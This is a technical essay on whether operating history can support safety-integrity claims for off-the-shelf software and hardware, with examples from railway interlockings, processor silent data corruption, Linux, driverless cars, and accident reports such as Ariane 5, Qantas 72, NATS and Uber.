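Many developers want to enter their operating hours into the formula and read off a SIL. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, argue that this usually fails because the formula's conditions do not hold. In their example, a client has logs showing that an operating system performed a function for about 100 million hours without failing. That is more than three times the hours needed to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, but they would still not accept a SIL 3 claim from those numbers alone.

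An update restarts the count of operating hours, because the new version may contain a fault that the old one did not. An operator who installs a new version every three months would need about 13,700 units to collect 30 million hours on each version. Fixing a fault also creates a new version. If a component fails for the first time after 29 million hours, its makers can leave the fault in and collect another 18 million hours, or fix it and collect 30 million on the new version. Counting the old hours toward the new version would assume that the repair worked and did no other damage.

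A new setting or input can invalidate a record even if nobody changes the program. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software that a certain combination of inputs switches into a maintenance mode, in which it returns internal data instead of performing its critical function. If that combination never occurred in the old application but sometimes occurs in the new one, the software will fail there despite a perfect history. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

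Some differences in use are tolerable. If no input is more than *r* times as frequent in the new application as in the old one, the failure rate can be at most *r* times as high. With *r* = 10, a record that supports a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour in the old application would support 10⁻⁶ an hour in the new one. There is no such limit if the new application has inputs that never occurred in the old one, which is why the maintenance mode is so damaging.

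Ladkin and Littlewood require the old and new distributions of inputs to be identical. For an operating system, they treat everything that arrives between start-up and shutdown as a single input, and require exactly the recorded sequences to occur again. This is stricter than is mathematically necessary, since new sequences are acceptable if they come from the same distribution. But nobody can realistically check the distribution of such long sequences, so their doubts about the client's claim are justified.

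Unnoticed failures weaken the claim. If users notice and report only a share *q* of the failures, a clean record needs 3/(*q*λ) hours. With one failure in ten reported, the 30 million hours become 300 million. Analog Devices says records are incomplete because a redundant unit may hide a failure, people tolerate software glitches, and some of the units a manufacturer counts as operating may be in storage. A checker's log is also incomplete, because it shows the outputs the checker rejected but not the wrong ones it released.

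The formula also treats 1,000 units running for one hour the same as one unit running for 1,000 hours. Suppose a program mishandles a date that occurs every five years. A thousand units can run for 3.4 years and accumulate 30 million hours without reaching that date, then all fail on the same day. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows for a nuclear protection system that assuming that test results are independent can make the assessment extremely optimistic. Software with a high failure probability may be very likely to pass a long trial if its successes tend to cluster.

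### The case for counting history

Despite these problems, operating history is still useful evidence. Users expose a component to combinations of inputs that no tester would think of, and using it in ten different applications amounts to ten separate trials by different teams. The 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had all passed 200 tests, but a million further inputs revealed faults in most of them. Long service can reveal faults in a commercial product in the same way.

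Some industries can also collect the hours quickly. LDRA's *IEC 61508*, a guide from a maker of software testing tools, describes the approach as more valid for cars because manufacturers produce so many of them. A million cars driven for an hour a day accumulate 12 million hours in 12 days. Those hours cover only 12 days of weather, however, so the manufacturer would still need records from other seasons.

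History is most useful when combined with other evidence. Suppose that analysis and proof have made assessors 90% sure that a small program has no dangerous fault, and the program then runs for 3 million hours without failing. A fault that caused a failure every 100,000 hours would almost certainly have shown up by now, and one that causes a failure every billion hours adds little risk. The worst case is a fault in between, with roughly one failure every 3 million hours. Even then, the expected failure rate is only about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ an hour. The same record without the earlier evidence gives 95% confidence only in a rate below 10⁻⁶. (An expected rate and a confidence limit are different measures, so the comparison is rough.)

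Ladkin and Littlewood mention published methods of this kind that give more practical but still cautious predictions. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) work out a related worst case. They consider many possible starting assumptions and find the lowest probability that the software will keep running without failure.

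Assessors need good reasons for their initial 90% confidence, and these are easier to find for small programs, as with Littlewood and Rushby's "possibly perfect" channel. Operating history therefore strengthens the case for a simple checker more than the case for the complicated product it checks.

### Containment in railway interlockings

Engineers can avoid most of these difficulties by not relying on the off-the-shelf part for safety. In this approach, called containment here, they assume that the part may produce any wrong output at any time, and they use a small trusted part to check its outputs. The off-the-shelf part's operating record then matters mainly for availability, since a computer that fails often will keep stopping the trains.

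*Hazard Analysis of a Fail-Safe Computer System based on COTS Components* (Schlözer, 2006) describes Siemens' Simis PC, in which several commercial computers running commercial software calculate the outputs and a fail-safe computer votes on the results. It first entered service in September 2003 in a mass transit interlocking in Vienna, and Siemens later offered it for main lines as well, in Europe, Asia and North America. The system had no operating history when it entered service, so the case for SIL 4 rested instead on a hazard analysis, which concluded that the design prevents design faults and detects failures well enough.

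The TAS Control Platform from Thales, launched in 2001, puts a layer of safety software between the railway application and the commercial hardware and operating system. Gerstinger, Kantz and Scherrer, who worked on it at Thales, explain that this lets the company replace the processor or the operating system without compromising safety. The application can use only a limited part of the operating system. The platform also tests the processor, memory, buses, clocks and disks continuously in the background so hidden faults do not accumulate.

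The platform can run on three computers with a majority vote, or on two that must agree, which is equally safe but less available. It can also run on a single computer, but developers must then write a second, deliberately different version of the application. Gerstinger and colleagues reported that the platform was operating in more than twenty countries.

Siemens' newer platform, DS3, does the voting in software instead of special hardware. *The development of the new DS3 safety platform* (Steffens and Valvoda, 2021) describes its first installation, at Achau in Austria. Two commercial computers each run four copies of the interlocking program on separate processor cores. Every 200 milliseconds, a voter compares the copies' results and sends the outcome to the connected equipment through a protected protocol. If one copy is wrong, the system stops it, restarts it and brings it back into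 step with the others.

The voter and the copies share untrusted computers and an untrusted operating system, so a single fault there might corrupt several of them. The copies therefore run with different safety mechanisms and arrange their data differently in memory, so that a fault in the operating system should affect them differently and cause a disagreement. But the interlocking logic is the same in every copy, so they would all repeat a mistake in it.

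Past use still helped justify that logic. Siemens moved the existing interlocking program to DS3 without changing it and showed in tests that it behaved the same on the old and new platforms. The program had been in development for over 30 years, so many of its early operating hours came from other versions. The computers, running a hardened version of Windows, had already been proven in SIL 2 control systems. The system started operating at Achau on 14 November 2020 with a four-day trial, during which operating staff took extra precautions. After the trial, the system took full responsibility for safety.

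By 2024, the architecture used a secure version of Linux (Steffens, *Interlocking in the Cloud*). Operators can install security patches and replace hardware while the interlocking keeps running. Each of those changes could reset the operating record that a proven-in-use claim relies on. With containment, the safety case does not depend on the commercial parts staying the same, although engineers still have to make sure the checks work with the new ones.

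CLEARSY's credit-card-sized safety computer uses two inexpensive commodity microcontrollers, both PIC32s. *Low Cost High Integrity Platform* explains that developers program the board in the B language and that the board switches off its outputs when it detects misbehaviour. CLEARSY (2025) says that the assessor Certifer certified the board to SIL 4 in 2021.

Another option is to buy commercial hardware that is already certified. *SIL 4 Interlocking Based on COTS Hardware* (Blaauboer, 2012) describes Eurolocking, an interlocking built from standard industrial controllers certified to SIL 4. Its Dutch designers, Movares, wanted to free railways from depending on a single manufacturer for maintenance and alterations. The controllers are off the shelf but were not developed as ordinary commercial computers, so this approach relies on neither containment nor a proven-in-use argument.

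Germany's rail infrastructure company, DB InfraGO, recently compared certified and uncertified platforms for running many signalling programs on shared computers. On these platforms, a virtualisation layer lets each program run as if it had its own machine. Ansar and Wissmann (2026), in *The virtualisation of safety architectures in Control Command and Signalling*, explain that a certified layer guarantees that one program cannot disturb another. However, every update to that layer needs strict control and new test evidence. With an uncertified layer, each supplier's safety software has to detect any disturbance.

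DB InfraGO plans to pursue the uncertified layer for interlockings. Most suppliers already have suitable safety software, so they can move their existing programs with little work. The platform still needs a trusted component to pass certain hardware measurements directly to the safety software, and the safety case must cover that component. Ansar and Wissmann think a certified layer may suit equipment on trains better, because some of it has strict timing requirements.

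### What railway records can support

The ELEKTRA interlocking shows how slowly railway systems accumulate operating evidence. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) reports that Alcatel Austria began developing it in 1985 and put the first one into operation in 1989. It has two channels with different designs to guard against design faults, and triplicated hardware to keep it running. About 15 were in operation by 1995. Even if all 15 had run since 1989, together they would have accumulated fewer than 800,000 hours.

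Alstom's *Interlocking solutions* reports a larger figure, 12 million hours of "safe and reliable operation" over ten years, for another interlocking, ElectroLogIXS. The table shows the lowest failure rate each record could support with 95% confidence, assuming no dangerous failure occurred.

| System | Record | Approximate hours | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElectroLogIXS | Over ten years | 12 million | below 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
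| ELEKTRA | About 15 installations, up to six years | at most 790,000 | below 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| DS3 at Achau | One installation, four years | 35,000 | below 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

None of these comes near 10⁻⁸, the upper limit for SIL 4. To reach it, ELEKTRA's 15 installations would have had to run for about 2,300 years without a dangerous failure. The case for SIL 4 therefore had to rest on the design and its analysis, and the operating record could only show that nothing was badly wrong.

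Alstom also gives an average of more than 11 years between failures. At that rate, the 12 million hours would include up to about 125 failures. A fail-safe design should stop the train when such a failure occurs. To support the safety claim, engineers therefore need to count the dangerous failures separately, and someone has to decide which ones were dangerous.

Steffens reports "100% availability" for the Achau interlocking after four years. This is encouraging for operators, who might worry that commercial computers would stop trains too often, but four years at one site is weak evidence of safety.

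Later ELEKTRA installations added more hours. Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002) reports that one with 188 points went into the marshalling yard at Wels. Thales, which later supplied ELEKTRA, says the system also operates in Hungary, Bulgaria and Switzerland. Thales' *LockTrac 6111 ESTW L90* cites about 20 years of successful use and more than 20,000 signals for another of its interlockings, the L90. Such figures show that many railways have adopted a product, but applying the formula requires the number of operating hours and failures.

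### Processors that silently miscalculate

Large computer fleets have far more operating hours than any railway, yet their failures can still go unnoticed. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, studied chips in Google's data centres. They estimate that about 5,000 chips per million have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, while the industry expects 100 to 500 or fewer. About 1,000 per million can silently miscalculate, so that a program finishes normally but gives a wrong result.

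The problem affected all 11 computing platforms in the study, at rates from 318 to 1,857 chips per million. SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, also puts the rate at around one in a thousand devices. Manufacturers aim for 100 defective parts per million in commercial products and almost none in cars. The data-centre figures therefore do not apply directly to automotive chips, which go through different tests.

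In tests on two of Google's platforms, the median defective chip gave 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one about every 51 days. With one chip in a thousand defective, the average over all chips is roughly 8 × 10⁻⁷ wrong outputs an hour, about 80 times the upper limit for SIL 4. This estimate is crude, because it uses the median chip and test programs, and many wrong outputs would be harmless in a real application. Most chips never make such an error, but a computer with a defective one may be wrong several times a year.

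Google noticed the problem only in 2016 or 2017. On one widely used platform, tests in the days before servers went into use found 12% of the defective machines. Later testing found 29%, monitoring for suspicious events found 49%, and checks inside users' own software found the remaining 10%. Manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of the selected chips that Google returned to them for investigation. Meta (2025) also reports that silent errors can go unnoticed for long periods. A claim that these processors were proven in use would have relied on logs that missed many of their failures.

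A processor can also become defective after passing every test. According to Mitra and colleagues, 29% of the returned chips failed tests that they had previously passed, usually long before the end of their expected lives. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 23 defective graphics processors that ByteDance had used to train language models. Their silent errors often arose later through aging and depended heavily on the data. Standard tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices. Rerunning the same training step with the data that had caused the error worked better.

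Earlier counts of defective machines are probably too low, because better checks keep finding more of them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Detecting Defect-Induced Silent Data Corruptions in CPUs* (2026) reports a study in which researchers from Stanford and Google ran new tests on more than 3,000 servers. Checks on individual instructions found 39% more defective servers than the test programs' own checks.

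These results strengthen the argument for containment. If one chip in a thousand is defective and the defects are independent, about one pair in a million will have two defective chips. Even then, a comparator would miss an error only if both chips made the same one at the same time. Independence may not hold for two chips from the same faulty batch. Mitra and colleagues consider full duplication too expensive for ordinary data centres, but an interlocking needs only a few computers.

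### Linux in safety systems

Linux has an enormous operating history, but its developers did not follow a safety standard and its users constantly update it. It also fails one of the formal conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood explain that the formula requires software to start each run in a defined state. Linux leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up so that it can use the contents to generate random numbers, which means each run may begin differently. This alone does not make Linux unsafe, but it means its operating hours do not fit the simple model.

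Carmakers can now buy a certified operating system based on Linux. Red Hat, a software company, announced in 2025 that its In-Vehicle Operating System had been certified to ASIL B. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. The certificate is for a "safety element out of context", which means the assessment relied on assumptions about how a car would use the system. Each carmaker has to check that those assumptions hold in its own design.

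Even certified software is hard to update. Red Hat's *Functional safety and continuous certification on Linux* says that certifying a complex automotive operating system can take three to five years, and that a small change can take most of another year. An operator cannot wait that long for a security patch. Red Hat proposes "continuous certification", in which the safety evidence is updated along with the software. The company has an interest in this approach because it sells the product, but the difficulty it describes is real.

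In October 2026, Red Hat (2026) announced a collaboration with Ferrous Systems to let developers use a safety-qualified version of the Rust programming language on its system. The Linux Foundation's ELISA project, which supports the use of Linux in safety-critical products, has added two tools. One analyses the code's history and the other tests the system under heavy load (Goodtech, *Linux dans les systèmes critiques*, 2026).

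Linux therefore has two different roles in safety systems. In Red Hat's product, it is a trusted part at ASIL B. In DS3, it supports SIL 4 applications without being trusted, because the copies and the vote should reveal its errors. This second role requires much less of Linux, and the SIL 4 grade applies to the whole arrangement.

### Retrained models and driverless mileage

Machine-learning components have trouble meeting every condition of a proven-in-use claim. A retrained model is a new version, and the change is harder to isolate than a repair to an ordinary program. A repair may alter only ten lines, but retraining can change millions of numbers that all affect each answer. The new model may be better on average and still fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly.

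Developers can recover part of the lost record by running the new model on old recordings. This works fairly well for a model that only recognises objects, since its answer does not change what the camera recorded. It works less well for a model that steers, because a different turn would have led to different pictures and different reactions from other drivers. Developers also have to label the recordings with correct answers, which is a large task for millions of hours of video.

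Inputs can change even if the model stays the same. If the operator moves the vehicles to a place with ten times as much fog but otherwise the same conditions, the failure rate could be up to ten times as high. New kinds of vehicle or unfamiliar road markings are worse, because the record puts no limit on the failure rate for inputs it does not contain.

Most of a perception model's errors also go unrecorded. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, nothing happens, so nobody notices. Engineers could compare the camera's results with another sensor's, but they would still miss errors that both make. Safety drivers also hide failures by taking over before they cause harm. For each takeover, someone has to estimate what the car would have done, so the count of failures depends partly on judgement.

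Crashes are easier to count, and the same formula works with miles instead of hours. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car does better would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, or 474 million with one. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would need six years to reach 300 million. If the developer retrained the model every three months, each version would cover only 12.5 million miles. Even with no fatal crashes, that would only show that the rate was below 24 per 100 million miles.

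Mileage is much better evidence about common events. If human drivers have a certain type of minor crash once per million miles, 3 million miles without one would be enough, and the same fleet would drive that far in about three weeks. A good record of minor crashes suggests that the car is competent in ordinary traffic. It is weaker evidence about fatal crashes, which may have different causes, such as a lorry in an unusual position at high speed.

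Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, apply their cautious methods to driverless vehicles as well as nuclear plants. They find that each additional failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed. They also find that assessors need a certain level of confidence before road testing begins, because otherwise even a long run of successes will eventually make them less confident. This can happen when the successes may be related, because a very long clean record raises the suspicion that the car has kept meeting the same easy conditions. The record then provides less evidence about how the car would perform in other conditions.

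If a car has a checker, its mileage is a record of the model and the checker together. Suppose the model makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 hours, and the checker catches all 3,000 of them in 3 million hours. Engineers can then be 95% confident that the checker misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 such errors. Multiplying the two rates gives fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, the same limit that 3 million hours without a dangerous failure would support for the pair. Analysing the checker's record separately therefore doesn't support a stronger safety claim for the current version. It becomes useful when the developer retrains the model but leaves the checker alone, because the checker's record still counts if the new model makes the same kinds of error as the old one.

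## Accident and incident reports: how checks failed in service

A fleet's mileage shows roughly how often its cars crash, but accident investigators can sometimes establish in detail which check failed and why. After the European launcher Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight in 1996, searchers recovered its two navigation units, whose memories still held a record of the error that had shut them down. That record helped the official inquiry board establish the technical cause "beyond reasonable doubt" (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*).

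### Errors missed or misread

Many railways detect trains with track circuits. A transmitter sends an electrical signal along the rails to a receiver, which holds a relay closed as long as the signal arrives. The wheels and axles of a train connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the relay opens and the control system treats that stretch of track as occupied. A broken wire or a failed transmitter also opens the relay and stops traffic, so engineers regard the design as fail-safe.

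On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train stopped near Fort Totten station on a track circuit that did not detect it. The automatic control system kept commanding the next train to travel at 55 mph, and the collision killed nine people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the failure to the circuit's electronic modules, made by General Railway Signal, the company that developed VPI. An unwanted oscillation in the transmitter was leaking into the receiver through the metal equipment rack and a shared power supply. It resembled the real signal closely enough to hold the relay closed even with a train on the rails.

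The track circuit's safety argument covered faults that remove the signal, but this fault supplied a false one. VPI's test patterns give its inputs some protection against false signals, but the Metro's receiver could not distinguish signals that had come along the rails from those that had not.

The circuit had been failing since maintenance work five days earlier. Trains lost their speed commands when they entered it, but most were moving fast enough to coast through to the next circuit. The train that stopped there had been moving more slowly, under manual control. The NTSB partly blamed the transit authority for not making sure that maintenance crews used a better track circuit test, which its engineers had developed after two near-collisions in 2005.

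On Qantas Flight 72, a filter detected false data but let some of it through about a second later. The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was cruising over the Indian Ocean on 7 October 2008. One of the three units that supplied its flight control computers with air data and other measurements began to send occasional false values, or spikes, marked as valid. Some of these were for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which the computers use to prevent a stall.

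The computers compared the angles from all three units with their median, then normally used the average of the first two. If one value suddenly departed from the median, they kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. Suppose the true angle was 2 degrees and the first unit sent a spike of 50. The median of 50, 2 and 2 is 2, so the computers detected the spike. But at the end of the 1.2 seconds, they accepted whatever values were present. If another spike arrived at that moment, the average became 26 degrees, and the computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. Only spikes about 1.2 seconds apart could cause this, because a single spike did no harm and a lasting error would have made the computers reject the unit.

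This happened twice in less than three minutes and injured more than 100 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) blamed a combination of the faulty unit and a "design limitation" in the software, as reported in SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian space-weather centre. Having several flight control computers did not help, because they all followed the same rule for handling spikes. The ATSB also found that the faulty unit had sometimes attached the label for one measurement to the value of another, so the computers could receive an altitude labelled as an angle. The signatures in coded arithmetic catch such mix-ups, but only where designers have applied them. Airbus later redesigned the filter.

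Another Airbus pitched down without a command on 30 October 2025. The NTSB's latest account is republished by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website. JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when it lost about 100 feet. It diverted to Tampa, and four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries. NTSB investigators attended an examination of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) at Thales in France. Airbus's preliminary assessment identified a concern with the design of the ELACs' software as a possible contributing factor. The NTSB's account does not identify the computer at fault or mention radiation. The agency has not determined a cause, and its investigation is still open.

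The radiation explanation comes from Airbus (2025), which announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". In an alert to airlines the same day, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), Airbus said the weakness affected only one type of ELAC running one software version, L104. In the worst case, the elevator could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier software on the same hardware did not have the problem, so airlines had to return to the previous version before the next flight.

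Airbus said around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 were still waiting for the change by 1 December. The FAA estimated in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) that about 550 American aircraft might need it, at three hours of work each. The suspect version was meant to protect against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*.

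The evidence for a solar cause is weak. SIDC points out that no burst of energetic solar particles was under way on 30 October and considers a cosmic ray more plausible. Either kind of particle can flip a bit in a computer. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (July 2026), from the European regulator EASA, gave no physical cause and still described an ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor".

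A software update could make a computer more vulnerable to radiation, because software can provide some of the protection. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains that airliners typically have memory that corrects flipped bits, but this does not protect the registers and cache inside the processor. Redundant channels are the main defence, and software can add another. For the A380's landing gear, Daniels and his colleagues stored three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another.

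Daniels suspects, though he admits he is guessing, that L104 introduced a function that the other channel did not cross-check and that lacked this kind of protection. If he is right, the design of the command and monitor pairs in Airbus computers did not fail, because the new function was outside the comparison. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, puts the upset at about four to five seconds and links it to a probable switchover between ELACs, based on preliminary American information. That would make the handover from one computer to another a possible cause too, but the NTSB's later text does not repeat the point.

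A check can also detect an event but choose the wrong response. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi, which relied on machine learning to interpret its surroundings, braked but ran over her before it stopped. According to Cruise's defect report to the US road safety regulator, the car's collision detection system then misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side collision, so it moved off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay where they were after a similar collision.

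Designers of a fail-safe system usually choose the safe state in advance. Pulling over makes sense after many collisions, since a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard. It was the wrong choice here because a person was under the car, and the system could not account for her without detecting her. The fallback therefore depended on perception, even though it was needed because perception is uncertain.

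### A whole service stopped by one flight plan

On 28 August 2023, a check at Britain's air traffic control company stopped a flight planning system that was working correctly for almost every flight. The system takes flight plans from a European centre, works out which part of each route lies in British airspace, and passes the details to controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains the failure.

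The flight plan that caused the failure was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It complied with the international rules, and the European centre had added extra waypoints, the named positions that define a route. The British system found where the aircraft would enter its airspace, then looked for the exit. It correctly rejected the first two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in France, coded DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there the code meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain. The system treated the two as the same waypoint and produced a route in which the aircraft would leave British airspace well before entering it.

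A check then found that such a route was not credible. It disconnected the system from the controllers' network and put it into maintenance mode so that corrupt data would not reach the controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same. Both systems had stopped within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival.

The check correctly stopped a wrong route, but it should not have stopped everything else as well. Staff already entered by hand the few plans that the automatic system rejected, so they could have entered this one too. Some voting schemes for railway interlockings avoid a full stop by restricting only the disputed outputs.

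There is some reason to stop a computer that finds an impossible route. The route may be a sign of damaged memory, and a computer with damaged memory could get the next plan wrong in a way that no check would notice. But the backup failed on the same plan within seconds, which made the plan a much more likely cause than two independent hardware faults. A system could therefore set aside any plan that has just stopped the main computer and let the backup continue with the rest.

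Manual entry could handle about 60 plans an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy period, so controllers had to restrict the number of flights. The Civil Aviation Authority estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million. Nobody reported a safety occurrence as a direct result. The fail-safe design worked as its builders intended, and the damage came from the loss of availability.

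The failure had not shown up in earlier operation because it required several conditions to coincide. The same flight had run on other days, but its exact track varied. Two waypoints outside British airspace had to share a code, one before the entry and one close to the exit. The airline's plan had to include the first but omit both the second and the true exit point, and the expanded version had to include the second. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide are thought to share a code with another.

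Engineers responded by adding filters that intercept such plans before they reach the system. The transport secretary told Parliament that, in the panel's view, the same circumstances were unlikely ever to recur (Haigh, 2024, *CAA publication of independent report into NATS technical failure*). That is reassuring about duplicated codes, but the filters alone would not help if some other unusual plan led to an impossible route.

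### Two identical units lost together

The British backup gave no protection because it ran the same program on the same data. Ariane 5 had the same weakness, but it could not stop and wait for repairs. It carried two inertial reference units, with identical hardware and software, to measure its attitude and movement. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so the main computer could switch over immediately if the first failed.

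About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, a program in the standby unit tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. The number was too large, so the processor raised an exception, a signal that an operation has failed. The specification required the unit to report any exception, store the details and shut down. The active unit failed at the same conversion less than a tenth of a second later and shut down too.

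The launcher now had no source of attitude data. Its main computer read the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that did not exist. The launcher veered off course, broke up and exploded. The failed unit was not fail-silent, because it sent a diagnostic message that the main computer could not distinguish from a measurement.

The calculation that failed was part of a program that aligns the unit before launch, and it had no purpose at that stage of the flight. On Ariane 4, the program kept running for a while after flight mode began so that the ground crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature because its launch sequence was different, but its engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that had worked well. Ariane 5 also gained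 horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large for its format.

The developers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80%, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large margin. That reasoning was wrong for horizontal velocity. Lions found no sign that anyone had checked the reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification.

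If the supplier had fed the unit simulated signals for an Ariane 5 flight, the failure would have appeared on the ground. In simulations of complete flights, software models replaced the real units. The board accepted the technical reasons for this, but it saw a clear risk in treating earlier use on Ariane 4 as proof that the units were suitable. Relying on that earlier use was in effect a proven-in-use claim, which the new launcher's inputs invalidated.

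The board mainly criticized the response to the exception. It found that the Ariane programme had a culture of addressing only random hardware faults, which a backup unit can cover. Here both units had the same design fault, and the rule led to the "switch-off of two still healthy critical units of equipment". The board wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until the best accepted methods show it is correct. It suggested that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates of attitude.

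That would probably have saved this flight, because guidance did not depend on the number that overflowed. It would not suit every exception, however, because a unit with a damaged processor may produce wild estimates and should drop out if the other unit is sound. When both units report the same exception at almost the same time, a doubtful estimate is better than none, because a launcher in flight has no safe state. A second unit with different software might also have survived, provided its developers had not made the same assumption about horizontal speed.

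### Checks weakened because they interrupted too often

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator at the wheel to supervise. The NTSB reconstructed what the system did in the last seconds:

| Time before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected an object and classified it as a vehicle |
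| 5.2 to 2.6 s | Changed the classification several times, between vehicle, other object and bicycle |
| 1.5 s | Planned to steer around the object |
| 1.2 s | Found that steering would not avoid it, and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 s | Ended the delay, warned the operator and began to slow gently |

The car's system never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path.

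Uber's developers added the delay deliberately because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. When the system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car only sounded a warning and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

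When the delay began, the car was travelling at about 19 m/s (69 km/h) and was some 22 m from the point of impact. By a rough calculation that ignores the time brakes take to build up force, braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed from about 63 km/h to about 28 km/h. It would also have given the woman more time to get clear. But the car still could not have stopped in time, since it needed about 26 m. The system lost more time in the four seconds before the delay, when it had detected an object but not recognised the danger.

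The car had another checker, the automatic emergency braking fitted by its manufacturer, Volvo. Uber disabled it during automated driving, partly so that it and Uber's own system would not interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its braking system active. The car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These were the manufacturer's own simulations, so they deserve some caution, but they suggest that a simple independent check would have helped.

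That left the human operator as the last check. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing the risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. The delay depended on that attention. Uber afterwards removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and kept Volvo's system on.

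False alarms also weakened a check at the Washington Metro, though nobody had decided to weaken it. Computers at the control centre compared reports from neighbouring track circuits and raised an alarm when a train seemed to disappear. They produced thousands of track circuit alarms a week, almost none of which pointed to an immediate danger. The NTSB found that staff had become so used to the alarms that they no longer served as a warning. Over five days, the faulty circuit at Fort Totten caused alarms that looked like all the others.

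False alarms were a real problem in both cases. A test car that brakes hard for plastic bags can cause rear-end collisions, and controllers cannot investigate a thousand alarms a day. But Uber delayed every alarm, including the true ones, and the Metro's staff discounted them all. Neither response helped the checker distinguish true alarms from false ones, so both reduced its coverage in practice.

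### What the reports leave out

An official report normally follows harm, a narrow escape or a large disruption. A backup computer that sets aside an awkward flight plan and keeps working does not prompt an inquiry. These seven cases were also chosen because a check failed. They are therefore good evidence that a kind of failure can happen and of the steps that lead to it, but they cannot show how often checks fail.

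Some reports include figures that help estimate how often a failure occurs. The ATSB reported that the Qantas upset was the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. By the formula for operating records, one failure in 28 million hours gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. Cruise estimated that, without the change to its software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might occur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. That estimate spans a factor of ten and comes from the company whose car was at fault.

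Reported facts can also change during an investigation. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* records that an early NTSB notice listed ten people injured on the JetBlue flight, less than half the later figure. In its report to the regulator, the airline blamed the second of the two ELACs, but the NTSB has not confirmed this. Conclusions about which check failed, and why, are less certain for this flight than for Ariane 5, where investigators had the units' memories, the program and a simulation that reproduced the error.

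The biggest gap in the record is the errors that checks catch. The landing gear software that Daniels worked on recorded how many corrupted values it repaired, but he does not know the numbers. He suspects that flipped bits are quite common at cruising altitude, and figures from SIDC support this. At the peak of a solar storm in November 2025, when radiation at cruising altitude reached nearly ten times its normal level, aircraft memory could suffer around 60 errors an hour per gigabyte. If errors rise in proportion to radiation, the normal rate would be about 6.

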